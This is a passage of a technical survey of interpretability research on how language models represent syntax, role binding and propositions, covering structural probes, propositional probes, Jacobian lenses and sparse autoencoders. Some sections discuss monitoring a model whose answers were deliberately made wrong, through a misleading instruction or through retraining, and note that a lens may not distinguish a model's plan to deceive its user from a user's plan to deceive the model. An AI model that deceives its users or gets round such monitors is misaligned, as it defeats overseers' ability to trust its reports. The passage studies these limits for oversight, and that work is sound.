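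A stricter score counts a link only if the probe finds it and gets its direction and label right. BERT-large scored 70%, Llama-2-7B 63% and Mistral-7B 61%, although BERT-large has about a twentieth as many parameters as the other two. BERT-large may have scored higher because information in Llama and Mistral flows only forwards, so only the later word's vector can reflect the relation between two words.

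The polar probe's two goals also conflict. In "big black dogs", both adjectives depend on "dogs" in the same way. If their links had the same length and direction, "big" and "black" would be at the same point, although they are two steps apart in the tree. Each link therefore needs a component of its own as well as the shared one. If the cosine between the two links is 0.5, for instance, the squared distance between the adjectives is 1 instead of the required 2. A network can therefore represent distance and type together only approximately.

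### Does the probe find the tree or build it?

The structural probe has little capacity to learn parsing from the annotated trees it is trained on, because it applies the same matrix to each word's vector without using the other words. Whatever it detects about the rest of the sentence must already be in that vector. Hewitt and Manning's baselines support this. Their untrained recurrent layer mixes information between words and has the same capacity as ELMo's first layer, but the probe found 17 percentage points fewer correct links with it than with ELMo's first layer. The untrained layer still did better than linking each word to the next, so part of any score reflects clues that don't depend on learned grammar.

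Word meanings are one such clue. Someone who saw only "dog", "bone" and "chewed" could guess how they are related. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell removed this clue by replacing many words in their test sentences with invented, English-looking words with suitable endings. They tested BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa with probes trained on normal text. With a variant of the structural probe trained to get the links right, accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points, though BERT was still 20.4 points ahead of the baseline vectors. With the structural probe itself, BERT's lead over a simple baseline fell by about half, and GPT-2 did slightly worse than linking each word to the next.

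Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that the models lack grammar. The probes were trained on meaningful sentences, so they may have relied on meaning even where the vectors also contained grammatical information. Training the probes on invented words too would be a fairer test, but there were not enough of these words.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, found that the accuracy of the structural and polar probes on Llama 2, Mistral and BERT-large hardly depended on how predictable a word was. They suggest that the probes should therefore work better on nonsense than on complex sentences. This only partly answers the earlier result, because they did not test invented words, and an unexpected real word still has a meaning and a usual part of speech.

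But they also found that the probes tend to link words that are close together in the sentence. Accuracy at linking a subject to its verb fell by about 40 percentage points when the two were three words apart. For words ten levels deep in the tree, the probes did about as well as the models' untransformed vectors. A single prepositional phrase was enough to cause errors. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the polar probe tends to link "are" to both "keys" and "cabinet", which makes the tree wrong. A tree should be most useful for sentences like this and the one about the chef and the store.

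The probe, the model or both may be at fault. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, which could bias the probe towards short links. The models might also store grammar imperfectly, or in a nonlinear form that B distorts. These differences are lost in average scores, and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) likewise found that accuracy varies widely between grammatical relations.

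### Do models use these distances?

The vectors could contain a tree that the model never uses. *What if This Modified That?* (2021) tested this by changing the tree and observing the model's output. The method needs sentences with two possible structures, such as "I saw the dog and the man ___ tall". The missing word is "was" if "the man" starts a new clause, and "were" if the speaker saw that both were tall. As *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) explains, the experimenter adjusts the activation vectors in small steps until a probe's output matches one of the two trees, then lets the model continue from the adjusted vectors.

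Changing the distances changed the predictions of a BERT model that fills in missing words, which is evidence of a causal link. Changing the depths had little effect, and there was no sign that a BERT model trained further to answer questions used the information. The adjustment is only guaranteed to change the probe's output, so it may alter other things in the vectors too. Probes with several layers also worked better than linear ones. The result therefore supports a role for distances in some form, but not specifically for the linear map that Hewitt and Manning proposed.

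A model may not depend on a component that closely tracks a grammatical relation. For example, some attention heads consistently attend from verbs to their subjects. When *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) forced such heads to attend to a different noun, the models' predictions still agreed more with the true subject than with that noun. Information about the subject must therefore also reach the prediction by other routes.

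If models relied on the geometry, we might expect those with more accurate trees to make fewer grammatical errors. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, looked for this pattern in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not. A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. The structural probe's accuracy explained only about 5% of the variation in the models' scores, which was not statistically significant. Two other probes for grammar did no better.

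The only significant relationship among 13 grammatical phenomena was for agreement between words such as "himself" and the nouns they refer to. Even this may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained to recover similarities in word meaning also predicted scores on irregular word forms.

Most models scored well on BLiMP, which makes any relationship across models harder to detect. But Agarwal and colleagues also compared results within each model. For four difficult sets of sentences, they checked whether the probe had found the link that mattered most, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong only 40 to 60% of the time for most models. Two unrelated tests would agree half the time if either had a 50% success rate.

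But sentence probabilities are an imperfect measure of what a model represents. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes to judge from activations whether a sentence is grammatical. On the same kind of sentence pairs, these probes did up to 13 percentage points worse than probabilities in small models, but up to 7 points better in large ones. Large models' activations can therefore contain grammatical information that their probabilities don't fully reflect. This somewhat weakens the case against the structural probe, but it isn't evidence that models use distances.

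### A relation between two vectors

If a network stores a tree as distances, no word's position means anything by itself. In the four-word example, "dogs" is one step from "bite" because of where both words are, and adding the same vector to every word would leave all the distances unchanged. A sparse autoencoder processes one activation vector at a time, so it could reconstruct the vectors for "dogs" and "bite" perfectly without a feature that represents the link between them.

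If each type of relation had a consistent direction, single vectors would be more informative. In "Dogs bite men", the position of "men" would be the position of "bite" plus a step in the object direction, and an autoencoder might learn a feature for "object". But like a simple role tag, that feature would not show which verb a noun belongs to in a sentence that uses "bite" twice. That would still require comparing the noun's vector with those of both verbs, which is why some researchers train dictionaries on differences between tokens instead.

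## Can a whole proposition be read out of a model's activations?

A proposition is a claim that can be true or false, such as "Greg lives in Italy". To read one from activations, a method has to find the words involved and determine which of them belong together and how they are related. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced a method that does this for simple facts about people. The method outputs a list of propositions, such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy), WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and LivesIn(Laura, Peru).

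They tested it on Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions, which has 40 layers and activation vectors of 5,120 entries. Every text described two people and gave each a country, an occupation and a favourite food, so a perfect list had six facts.

### From words to facts

The method starts with four linear probes, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. For each word in its category, a probe has a direction equal to the average activation for that word minus the average over the category. At each token, the probe takes the inner product of the layer-20 activation with every direction. It outputs the word with the highest result, or nothing if all the results are below a threshold.

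A lookup procedure then assembles the words into facts:

1. Run the name probe at every token and keep the tokens where it finds a name.
2. Run the other three probes and keep the tokens where they find a country, occupation or food.
3. For each of those tokens, compute a "binding similarity" to every name token and choose the name with the highest value.
4. Add a fact that combines the name with the word. The word's category determines the relation, so a country always produces LivesIn.

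Because the method builds facts from parts, it needs one direction per word instead of one per pair of words.

### Finding the binding subspace

The similarity in step 3 must depend only on the markers that bind the words, not on what the words mean. Feng and Steinhardt had found that an activation is roughly the sum of a content vector and a binding ID, but they had measured only the differences between particular IDs. They did not know which directions IDs can occupy, or how a name's ID relates to its attribute's. Feng and colleagues assumed that some matrix H makes b_E(k)ᵀ H b_A(l) large only when k = l, where b_E(k) is the binding ID of the name in pair k and b_A(l) is the binding ID of the attribute in pair l.

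They erased the binding from a text such as "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru" and looked for changes that restored it, because fitting H to labelled examples would capture only the IDs in those examples.

1. Estimate the average difference between the first and second names' activations over 200 texts, and do the same for the countries.
2. Add half the difference between names to the activation of "Alice" and subtract half from that of "Bob", so that their IDs meet in the middle. Treat the countries the same way. The model can now only guess who lives where.
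3. Add a small vector x to "Alice" and subtract it from "Bob". Add another vector y to "Laos" and subtract it from "Peru".
4. Ask where each person lives, and average the probabilities of the two correct answers. Call the result F(x, y).

Changing only the names should not help, because the countries still have identical IDs. The answers improve only if x and y match. The simplest function that behaves this way is

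F(x, y) = 0.5 + xᵀHy.

For example, in one dimension with H = 0.1, F is 0.6 when x and y are both 1, 0.4 when x is 1 and y is −1, and 0.5 when either is 0. Differentiating F once with respect to x and once with respect to y gives H. A matrix of second derivatives is called a Hessian, so Feng and colleagues call this a Hessian-based method.

A singular value decomposition then splits H into pairs of directions, one for names and one for attributes, each with a weight σ that measures how strongly the pair affects binding. Feng and colleagues kept the 50 pairs with the largest weights. The binding similarity of tokens s and t is

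d(s, t) = Σᵢ σᵢ² (uᵢ · zₛ)(uᵢ · zₜ),

where zₛ and zₜ are their layer-15 activations and the uᵢ are the 50 name directions. Suppose there were only one direction, with a weight of 1, and "Greg" had a coordinate of 1 along it, "Laura" −1 and "nurse" 0.8. The similarity of "nurse" to "Greg" would be 0.8 and to "Laura" −0.8, so the nurse would be Greg. Using the name directions for both tokens works only if a name and its attribute have similar markers, which the original account of binding IDs did not require.

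To check that the model uses this subspace, Feng and colleagues took texts about three people and swapped two names' coordinates there. The model then swapped those people's countries. This worked even when the swap involved the third person in the text, although H came from texts about two people. A subspace trained directly to make such swaps between two people failed for swaps between the second and third, and random subspaces failed altogether.

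The similarity score was less reliable than the exchanges. In an example with three people, it did not clearly distinguish the second person from the third. Feng and colleagues suggest that the method may be too noisy for more than two entities.

### Stories, translations and wrong answers

Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on simple English templates, then tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5-turbo had written from the same kinds of facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the model itself about each fact. They also created situations in which the model's answers were unreliable, for example by starting the text with an instruction that led the model to answer wrongly, or by retraining it to give wrong answers about Spanish texts.

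"Overlap" in the table is the number of facts that appear in both the output and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either. If the correct list has six facts and the output has five of them plus one wrong one, the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71.

| Text | Probes: all facts right | Probes: overlap | Model's answers: all facts right | Model's answers: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Normal conditions* | | | | |
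| Templates | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| *Misleading instruction* | | | | |
| Templates | 98% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.49 |
| Stories | 55% | 0.90 | 4% | 0.48 |
| Spanish stories | 24% | 0.76 | 6% | 0.51 |
| *Retrained model* | | | | |
| Spanish stories | 9% | 0.68 | 0% | 0.00 |

These results depend on the binding subspace. With a random subspace, overlap on the templates fell to 0.33, the score for finding all the words but attributing every fact to the same person. On harder texts, many of the errors come from the word-level probes. The food probe, for example, found the right two foods in every template but in only 58% of the Spanish stories. If the four probes made their errors independently, they would find all the words in about 68% of the English stories and 35% of the Spanish ones, and missed words would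 explain more of the failures than wrong pairings.

The misleading instruction came before the facts, so it could have changed the activations at every later word, but the probes' accuracy hardly moved. This is useful for monitoring, though not very surprising, since a model that follows an instruction to answer wrongly may still have understood the text. The probes did get worse on the retrained model, which is a harder case. In another test, the texts gave the genders of two people whose occupations have strong gender stereotypes. The probes' pairings were biased towards the stereotypes, though less than the model's answers. Stereotypes therefore seem to affect the binding itself as well as the answers, and a probe cannot correct a pairing that the model has stored wrongly.

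The main limitation is the closed vocabulary, which had between 14 and 60 words per category and only three relations. Even with a larger vocabulary, the relation would still come from the type of word, so if the probes paired "Greg" with "Italy", they would produce LivesIn(Greg, Italy) from "Greg has never lived in Italy" or "Greg used to live in Italy".

It also would not help with sentences in which both participants are people. Swapping s and t does not change d, so the similarity can indicate that Greg and Laura belong together but not which of them treated the other. Feng and colleagues say a more general method would have to handle role–filler binding and changes of state. Zhang and McCoy's probes, built from tensor product representations, do recover the filler of a given role, but they too require a known set of words and roles.

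### A lens that lists words

Some methods use the model's own vocabulary instead of a fixed list of facts. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens finds, for every token the model can produce, the direction that on average makes the model more likely to output that token now or later.

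To find it, they measured how a small change to the activation hₗ at layer l and position t affects the final layer's vector at the same position and at later ones. This effect is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. They averaged it over positions and 1,000 texts:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t), for t′ ≥ t.

A language model turns its final vector into one score per token by multiplying it by a matrix W_U. The lens replaces all layers after l with Jₗ, so the token scores are W_U Jₗ hₗ, ignoring a rescaling step. Each row of W_U Jₗ is the lens direction for one token. Averaging over many texts is meant to separate words the model is generally ready to use from words an activation happens to produce in one context.

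Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives the example prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens's output at intermediate layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Unlike a propositional probe, the lens can therefore reveal an intermediate step that nobody specified in advance.

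Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of nonnegative weighted sums of a few lens directions, usually no more than 25. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation, but it has a large effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item in some category and then name it. Swapping the J-space part of one item's vector for another's put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector did so in only 5%.

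A sum of lens directions is, by construction, a bag of features. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that an output containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three concepts are bound together. They think it plausible that the model gives them roles or combines them into relations that the lens cannot detect.

The lens's single-token vocabulary may be part of the problem. In an invited response in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long suggest that the model's true workspace might include role-tagged features, such as separate representations for a dog as agent and a dog as patient. No single token means "dog as agent", so the lens would have no direction for that feature even if the model did.

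An improved version of the lens, the R-lens, has the same limitation because its output is still a ranked list of tokens. *R-lens* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) changes only how the derivatives are calculated. It treats certain quantities in the network as constants, such as the factor that rescales each vector, so that fewer errors build up as the calculation works back through the layers. The model's activations stay the same, according to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the notes to the released lenses. The R-lens gives clearer results at early layers. For example, in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, it found "Japan" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the J-lens.

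### Testing the lens for roles

Whether the J-space contains roles matters to anyone who wants to use it to monitor a model. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model. They looked for roles in Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT.

They used groups of four sentences that vary whether a person is the agent or the patient and whether that person comes first or second. After each sentence, they asked the model who had performed the action. The table shows one group, with the question "Who treated someone?" The last column gives the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second.

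| Sentence | Probability of "doctor" | Probability of "lawyer" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | 99.4% | 0.02% | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | 99.5% | 0.02% | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | 26.7% | 72.6% | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | 8.5% | 90.9% | −2.38 |

The sign is correct every time, whichever person comes first. The model is less certain when the lawyer is the agent, perhaps because doctors usually do the treating.

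The main tests used 2,400 sentences about a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, or a driver and a passenger. The sentences covered four grammatical constructions, including active and passive. About three-quarters of the way through each model, Dawlah and colleagues took the activation at the end of the sentence and approximated it with 16 lens directions. They then trained linear probes to identify the person's role from the whole activation, the J-space part, the remainder, or a random 16-dimensional subspace. Chance accuracy was 50%.

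| Information given to the probe | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything outside the J-space part | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The random subspaces score nearly as low as the J-space part, so most of the drop from 98% to under 60% comes from using only 16 dimensions. The J-space part did slightly worse than the random subspaces in all three models, so the lens seems to capture roles no better than randomly chosen directions do. Dawlah and colleagues also tried probes that multiply entries of the vector together, which a tensor product code might require, but the J-space still scored below the random subspace.

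### Do the probes detect roles in general?

The probes that reached 98% accuracy could have learned something specific to each pair of people, so their accuracy does not show that the end of the sentence has a single direction for "agent". Dawlah and colleagues trained probes on two pairs, such as doctor/nurse and teacher/student, and tested them on the third. At the end of the sentence, accuracy fell to 28% for the whole activation and 32% for the J-space part. If each pair had its own unrelated directions, the scores should be near 50%, so scores this low mean that the rule the probes had learned tended to hold in reverse for the new pair. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this reversal to the way they set up the test, since it happened with every source of information.

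Probes at the person's own token transferred better, scoring 59 to 64% on new pairs with the whole activation and 51 to 52% with the J-space part. Even a perfect probe would average only 75% in a group like the one in the table, because information flows only forwards in these models. The vector at "doctor" is identical in "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer", so no probe at that token could distinguish the two.

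The transfer scores also don't measure how much information a vector contains. In Qwen3.6-27B, the random subspace scored 71% and the whole activation only 59%, although the whole activation includes everything in the subspace. The larger vector probably gave the probe more opportunities to learn patterns that held only for the training pairs. The results are weak evidence for a general signal of role outside the J-space.

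### Changing the role and removing the J-space

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change a person's role by adding a vector to the activation at that person's token. A vector that only makes the model more likely to output "doctor" would raise the log-odds by the same amount in all four sentences. A vector that makes the doctor the agent should have a larger effect when the doctor is the patient, because in the other sentences the doctor is already the agent. It should therefore shrink the log-odds gap between the two kinds of sentence, which is about 10 in the example.

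The most effective vectors came from measuring which change to the activation most increased the log-odds of the person's name. In Gemma-3-12B, adding such a vector raised the log-odds by 0.94 and subtracting it lowered them by 0.99, while a random vector had almost no effect. But the gap did not shrink. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the strongest version moved the log-odds by an average of 1.26 and widened the gap by 0.18, while a vector for someone not in the sentence widened it by 0.22. In Qwen3.6-27B, the vectors did not consistently move the answers in the intended direction.

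The vectors changed which name the model gave without changing who had done what. This is less surprising because Dawlah and colleagues selected the vectors for their effect on the model's output, and a vector that makes the model say "doctor" need not have anything to do with being the agent. Their selection method also did not restrict the vectors to the J-space, although the vectors probably resemble lens directions, which come from similar derivatives.

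A check on the method also failed. Exchanging the lens components for "doctor" and "nurse" should make the model more likely to output "nurse", as similar exchanges did for Gurnee and colleagues. The probability of "nurse" rose by less than half a percentage point in all three models, below the required minimum of five points. Dawlah and colleagues therefore cannot rule out that their edits were too weak to affect binding. They edited a single layer, and usually a single token, whereas Gurnee and colleagues exchanged components at every token when they changed the item represented in the model.

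In the last experiment, they removed the 10 most active lens directions from the activation and asked the model about roles again. As a control, they asked which person matched a description of an occupation. The "extra loss" in the table is the proportion by which the model's preference for the correct role shrank, minus the corresponding proportion for the control question.

| Model | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Extra loss, lens directions | Extra loss, random directions |
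|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.0% | 76.8% | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.3% | 73.6% | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 99.0% | 74.0% | 0.275 | 0.006 |

These results are for the person's own token. At the end of the sentence, removing the lens directions had almost no effect in any model.

Gemma-3-27B-IT is the clear exception to the negative results, and its result held under two other versions of the lens, including the R-lens. Dawlah and colleagues note that its size or its instruction tuning could be responsible. Size alone is a poor explanation, because Qwen3.6-27B is just as large. The smaller Gemma model had nearly the same loss, but they did not count it because the control question was not a fair comparison for that model. The effect may therefore be common to the Gemma family and have little to do with size or tuning.

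Removing the J-space damages binding even though probes can hardly find roles in it. This is possible because a vector can contain something that binding requires without containing the role itself. A binding ID would be one example, since a probe that reads one token at a time cannot detect a match with another token. When a sentence mentions the person before the role, the person's vector does not yet contain the role, so any damage from removing the J-space there must come from losing something else that the model uses later.

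### Pairings or an open vocabulary

Propositional probes recover who has which attribute, but only for words and relations that researchers have chosen in advance. The lens covers tens of thousands of tokens and can reveal concepts nobody was looking for, but it does not connect them. One could try combining the two by using the lens to find candidate words and a binding subspace to pair them. This would remove the need for a separate probe for each category, but it would not determine the relation between two words, the role of each, or whether the text affirms or denies the connection. It would also miss any word that the lens finds at a different token from the one carrying the word's binding ID.

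A model can also be trained to describe activations in full sentences, as natural-language autoencoders do. Sentences can express who did what to whom, so the output format no longer rules out relations. Gurnee and colleagues warn that such methods require far more resources than the lens and may produce descriptions that the activations do not support. Reversed roles would be especially hard to notice, because all the words in the description would be right. Dawlah and colleagues propose testing these autoencoders on Gemma-3-27B-IT. Paired sentences like theirs would expose such reversals in that test.

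## What do sparse autoencoders report when the underlying code is relational?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes every activation vector as a list of active features, even if the network built that vector by binding items to roles. If the network binds with additive matrices, Wattenberg and Viégas expect an SAE to find several features for one concept, which they call feature multiplicity. If it binds with outer products, they expect even more features, many too rare for the SAE to find. They call these undetected features dark matter.

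### One copy per slot

Suppose a network has m = 1,000 concepts, each with a random unit direction vᵢ. A vector x contains each concept independently with probability 1/1,000, so it contains one concept on average. Given enough examples of x, a capable dictionary learner should find all 1,000 directions.

Now suppose the network stores ordered pairs as z = x + Ay, where y is a second vector of the same kind and A is a fixed random matrix. Written out, this is

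z = a₁v₁ + … + a₁₀₀₀v₁₀₀₀ + b₁Av₁ + … + b₁₀₀₀Av₁₀₀₀.

The directions Avᵢ are nearly perpendicular to the directions vᵢ, and all the coefficients are independent. The vector z is therefore a sparse sum of 2,000 random directions, and the SAE should find 2,000 features. If v₇ stands for "dog" in the first slot, Av₇ stands for "dog" in the second. Wattenberg and Viégas call such copies echo features. Three slots would give 3,000 features, and a tree with eight leaves would give 8,000.

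The dictionary does not show which features form a pair, and a network with 2,000 unrelated concepts would produce the same kind of dictionary. Someone who knew A could compute any feature's echo, but an SAE does not learn A.

Wattenberg and Viégas regard echo features as a kind of false positive, because two directions stand for one concept. That is debatable, since "dog in the second slot" is a real property of the input, and a list of features without it would be less informative. The more serious problem is that the list omits the connection between the two features, even though the network has it. Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that a network with unanalysed role tags lacks this connection itself.

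The derivation also assumes that SAEs are good at finding directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on artificial vectors with 100 entries, each a sum of about 20 out of 3,200 random directions. Three common types of SAE explained 67 to 73% of the variation but recovered almost none of the true directions. A fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of coefficients, recovered nearly all of them in one setting. In the other setting, every type found only the most frequent features. These vectors have many more active features than z, which has about two, and far fewer dimensions. Still, the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions.

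### A million combinations

With an outer product, every combination of concepts has its own direction. Let π be a linear map that shortens the grid xyᵀ to an ordinary vector. Then

r = π(xyᵀ) = the sum over all i and j of aᵢbⱼ π(vᵢvⱼᵀ).

With m = 1,000 concepts in each slot, there are m² = 1,000,000 candidate features. The largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained in 2023 had 131,072 directions, enough for 13% of them.

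Rare combinations are also harder for an SAE to learn. In the example, each concept occurs in one vector in 1,000, and each combination in one in a million. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion vectors, which would include about 8,000 examples of each combination. But if two concepts each occurred in only one vector in 100,000, their combination would occur in one in 10 billion, and the same data would contain less than one example on average. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough for an SAE to find even when "inspiring architecture" is not.

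There is evidence that SAEs neglect rare items. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that the most common tokens each have their own feature, while less common tokens share features. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text usually lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, whereas SAEs trained on chats had them. They also note that much of an SAE's reconstruction error can be predicted from the activation vector, so the error has some structure, but it is unknown whether that structure is relational.

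Networks may avoid the million combinations when the two parts vary independently. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows that when each part has its own subspace, the number of dimensions needed grows with the sum of the number of values each part can take, not the product. Two variables with 1,000 values each then need 1,998 dimensions instead of a million. But CLIP seems to combine each colour-shape pair in its own way, which is closer to the m² case.

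Binding IDs could be another kind of dark matter. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that IDs only have to be far apart within one text, so they could be effectively random across texts. An SAE would then have no recurring direction to learn. Dai and colleagues found order directions that make this less likely, since the second entity in different lists gets a similar marker.

### Detecting toxicity and reducing it

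Echo features could also explain why the best direction for detecting a property is sometimes a poor one for changing behaviour, which Wattenberg and Viégas call a predict/control discrepancy. In their example, a layer adds a matrix A times the previous token's vector to each token's vector. If v is the direction for toxic content, a toxic word contributes v at its own position and Av at the next one.

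Two probes could both be accurate and still read different vectors. A probe trained on many positions might read v + Av, while one trained only on the last token of each prompt might read Av alone if that token is always a harmless word such as "the".

Suppose that later layers choose a toxic next word according to the score

0.9⟨x, v⟩ + 0.1⟨x, Av⟩,

and that v and Av are perpendicular. Subtracting Av, the direction from the second probe, lowers the score by 0.1. A vector of the same length in the best direction, which is proportional to 0.9v + 0.1Av, lowers it by 0.91. The second probe detects toxicity well, but its direction is nine times less effective at reducing it. With many echo features for toxicity, researchers would have to find the right mixture by experiment.

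Wattenberg and Viégas acknowledge that this account is speculative, and a probe can also pick up correlations that the network never uses. Recent evidence confirms the discrepancy but not their explanation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts, and compared the changes in output scores. Few features had an effect in one consistent direction. Features for facts, such as a city's country, more often had effects confined to a few directions, while features for copying or applying a rule from the prompt had scattered effects.

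Effects can be scattered without echoes, since a feature that helps the model copy a word should change the output differently depending on the word. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) adds that later layers can make features reinforce or suppress one another, so their combined effect need not be the sum of their separate effects. Better evidence for the echo account would be a set of features, paired by a single matrix, where editing both members of a pair works but editing only one does not.

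### Signs of composition in SAE features

Wattenberg and Viégas point out that in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary, one feature was active on prepositions in scientific and statistical text, and another on prepositions in text about poetry. The dictionary had no single feature for English prepositions. An outer product of "preposition" with the topic could produce the two topic-specific features.

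They also mention a 2024 report of many SAE features for predicted next tokens, which could be echoes of features for the current token. However, a language model has to represent its predictions somehow, and "the next word is a verb" is a different property from "this word is a verb". *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) found "say-a-verb" features with strong direct connections to the model's output matrix. Hoang and colleagues mention a feature that matches the previous-token example more closely, since it is active on every token that follows a punctuation mark.

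*SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which generates descriptions of features, lists a few pairs of features with related meanings but nearly perpendicular directions. One pair, described as "lessons learned" and "lessons", had a cosine of 0.09. Echo features should look like this, but these are selected examples, and similar descriptions don't establish that two features stand for the same concept in different slots.

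Zhang and McCoy trained SAEs on vectors for sentences in which each of 77 nouns could be a subject or an object, which is close to a test with two slots. The SAEs trained without labels had feature-quality scores of up to 98%, but these scores can't show whether the SAEs had separate features for the two roles. A feature for "actor" in either role would score about 99% as a feature for "actor as subject", because only about one in 77 of the other sentences has "actor" as its object.

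In an Othello network, sparse autoencoders missed most of the board state features. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) cites a report titled "Sparse autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT". Linear probes can read such features almost perfectly. Binding may not be the cause, though, because every board specifies the state of all 64 squares, which violates the sparse autoencoder's assumption that few features are active at once.

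### Adding an adjective

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether SAE features combine as a bag of features should. They first used artificial vectors made from 70 known features. When the SAE was wide enough, its list for a combination of two features was close to the two features' separate lists put together.

In real models, by contrast, adding adjectives switched off roughly 20 to 60% of the features that had been active at the noun, and more adjectives switched off more features. The experiment compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel", using 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each. The pattern was similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

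Under the rule x + Ay, an adjective should add features without removing the noun's own, so the lost features seem to favour a code in which combinations have their own directions. But adding "yellow" also changes the word before "shovel", so a feature for "the previous word is *a*" should switch off even under the additive rule. The count of lost features includes any such feature, so counting only features that describe the noun itself would be a better test.

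Bolik and colleagues found two other explanations insufficient. One was interference between directions that are not quite perpendicular. The other was absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one. SAEs designed to reduce absorption lost features in much the same way.

### Variants that the training creates

An SAE can produce variants of a concept even if the network does no binding. One cause is a larger dictionary, which can split a feature into several. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a cat feature that splits into features for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats. Another cause is correlation between features. If prepositions and scientific topics often occur together, an SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by using one combined feature, even though the network just adds the two features.

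Hierarchy among features leads to absorption. A feature for "begins with *e*" may stay inactive on "elephant" because the elephant feature already includes that information. Training details also affect which features an SAE learns. In *MetaSAEs* (2026), changing the training penalty split one feature for "let" into three, for suggesting, changing the subject and giving permission. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn substantially different features.

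Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a further possibility, feature sharding, in which several features write nearly the same direction but are active in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their output directions had a cosine of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations had almost the same effect on its output. The features were active 316 and 57 times respectively, but only 7 times together. Of all the pairs with similar directions that they examined, 21.5% were active at largely separate positions, as in sharding. In another 15.3%, one feature was active mostly where the other was, which is compatible with absorption.

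These explanations make different predictions about the variants of a concept.

| Explanation | Directions of the variants | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Echo features | Nearly perpendicular, with one matrix linking many pairs | Each variant goes with one slot |
| Outer product | Different for each combination, but built from shared parts | Rare combinations are missing |
| Combined features | Sums of the separate directions | The concepts often occur together |
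| Splitting | Share a common part | More variants in larger dictionaries |
| Absorption | The specific direction includes the general one | The general feature has gaps |
| Sharding | Nearly parallel | Variants are active in separate contexts |

The preposition features could each be a product of a topic and a part of speech, or a sum of the two. One could test this by subtracting the direction for prepositions in poetry from the direction for prepositions in science, then doing the same for verbs. If the network adds topic and part of speech, and the SAE has combined them into single features, the two differences should be about equal, apart from scaling, because each is "science" minus "poetry". If the network instead takes the outer product of random directions, the differences should be nearly perpendicular.

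Standard checks for duplicates would miss echo features. Researchers usually look for pairs with similar directions, and sometimes for pairs that are active together. Echo features have nearly perpendicular directions and, in the idealised derivation, are active independently. *C²R* (2026) reduced the similarity between SAE directions by adding a constraint to training, but this result provides little evidence about echo features.

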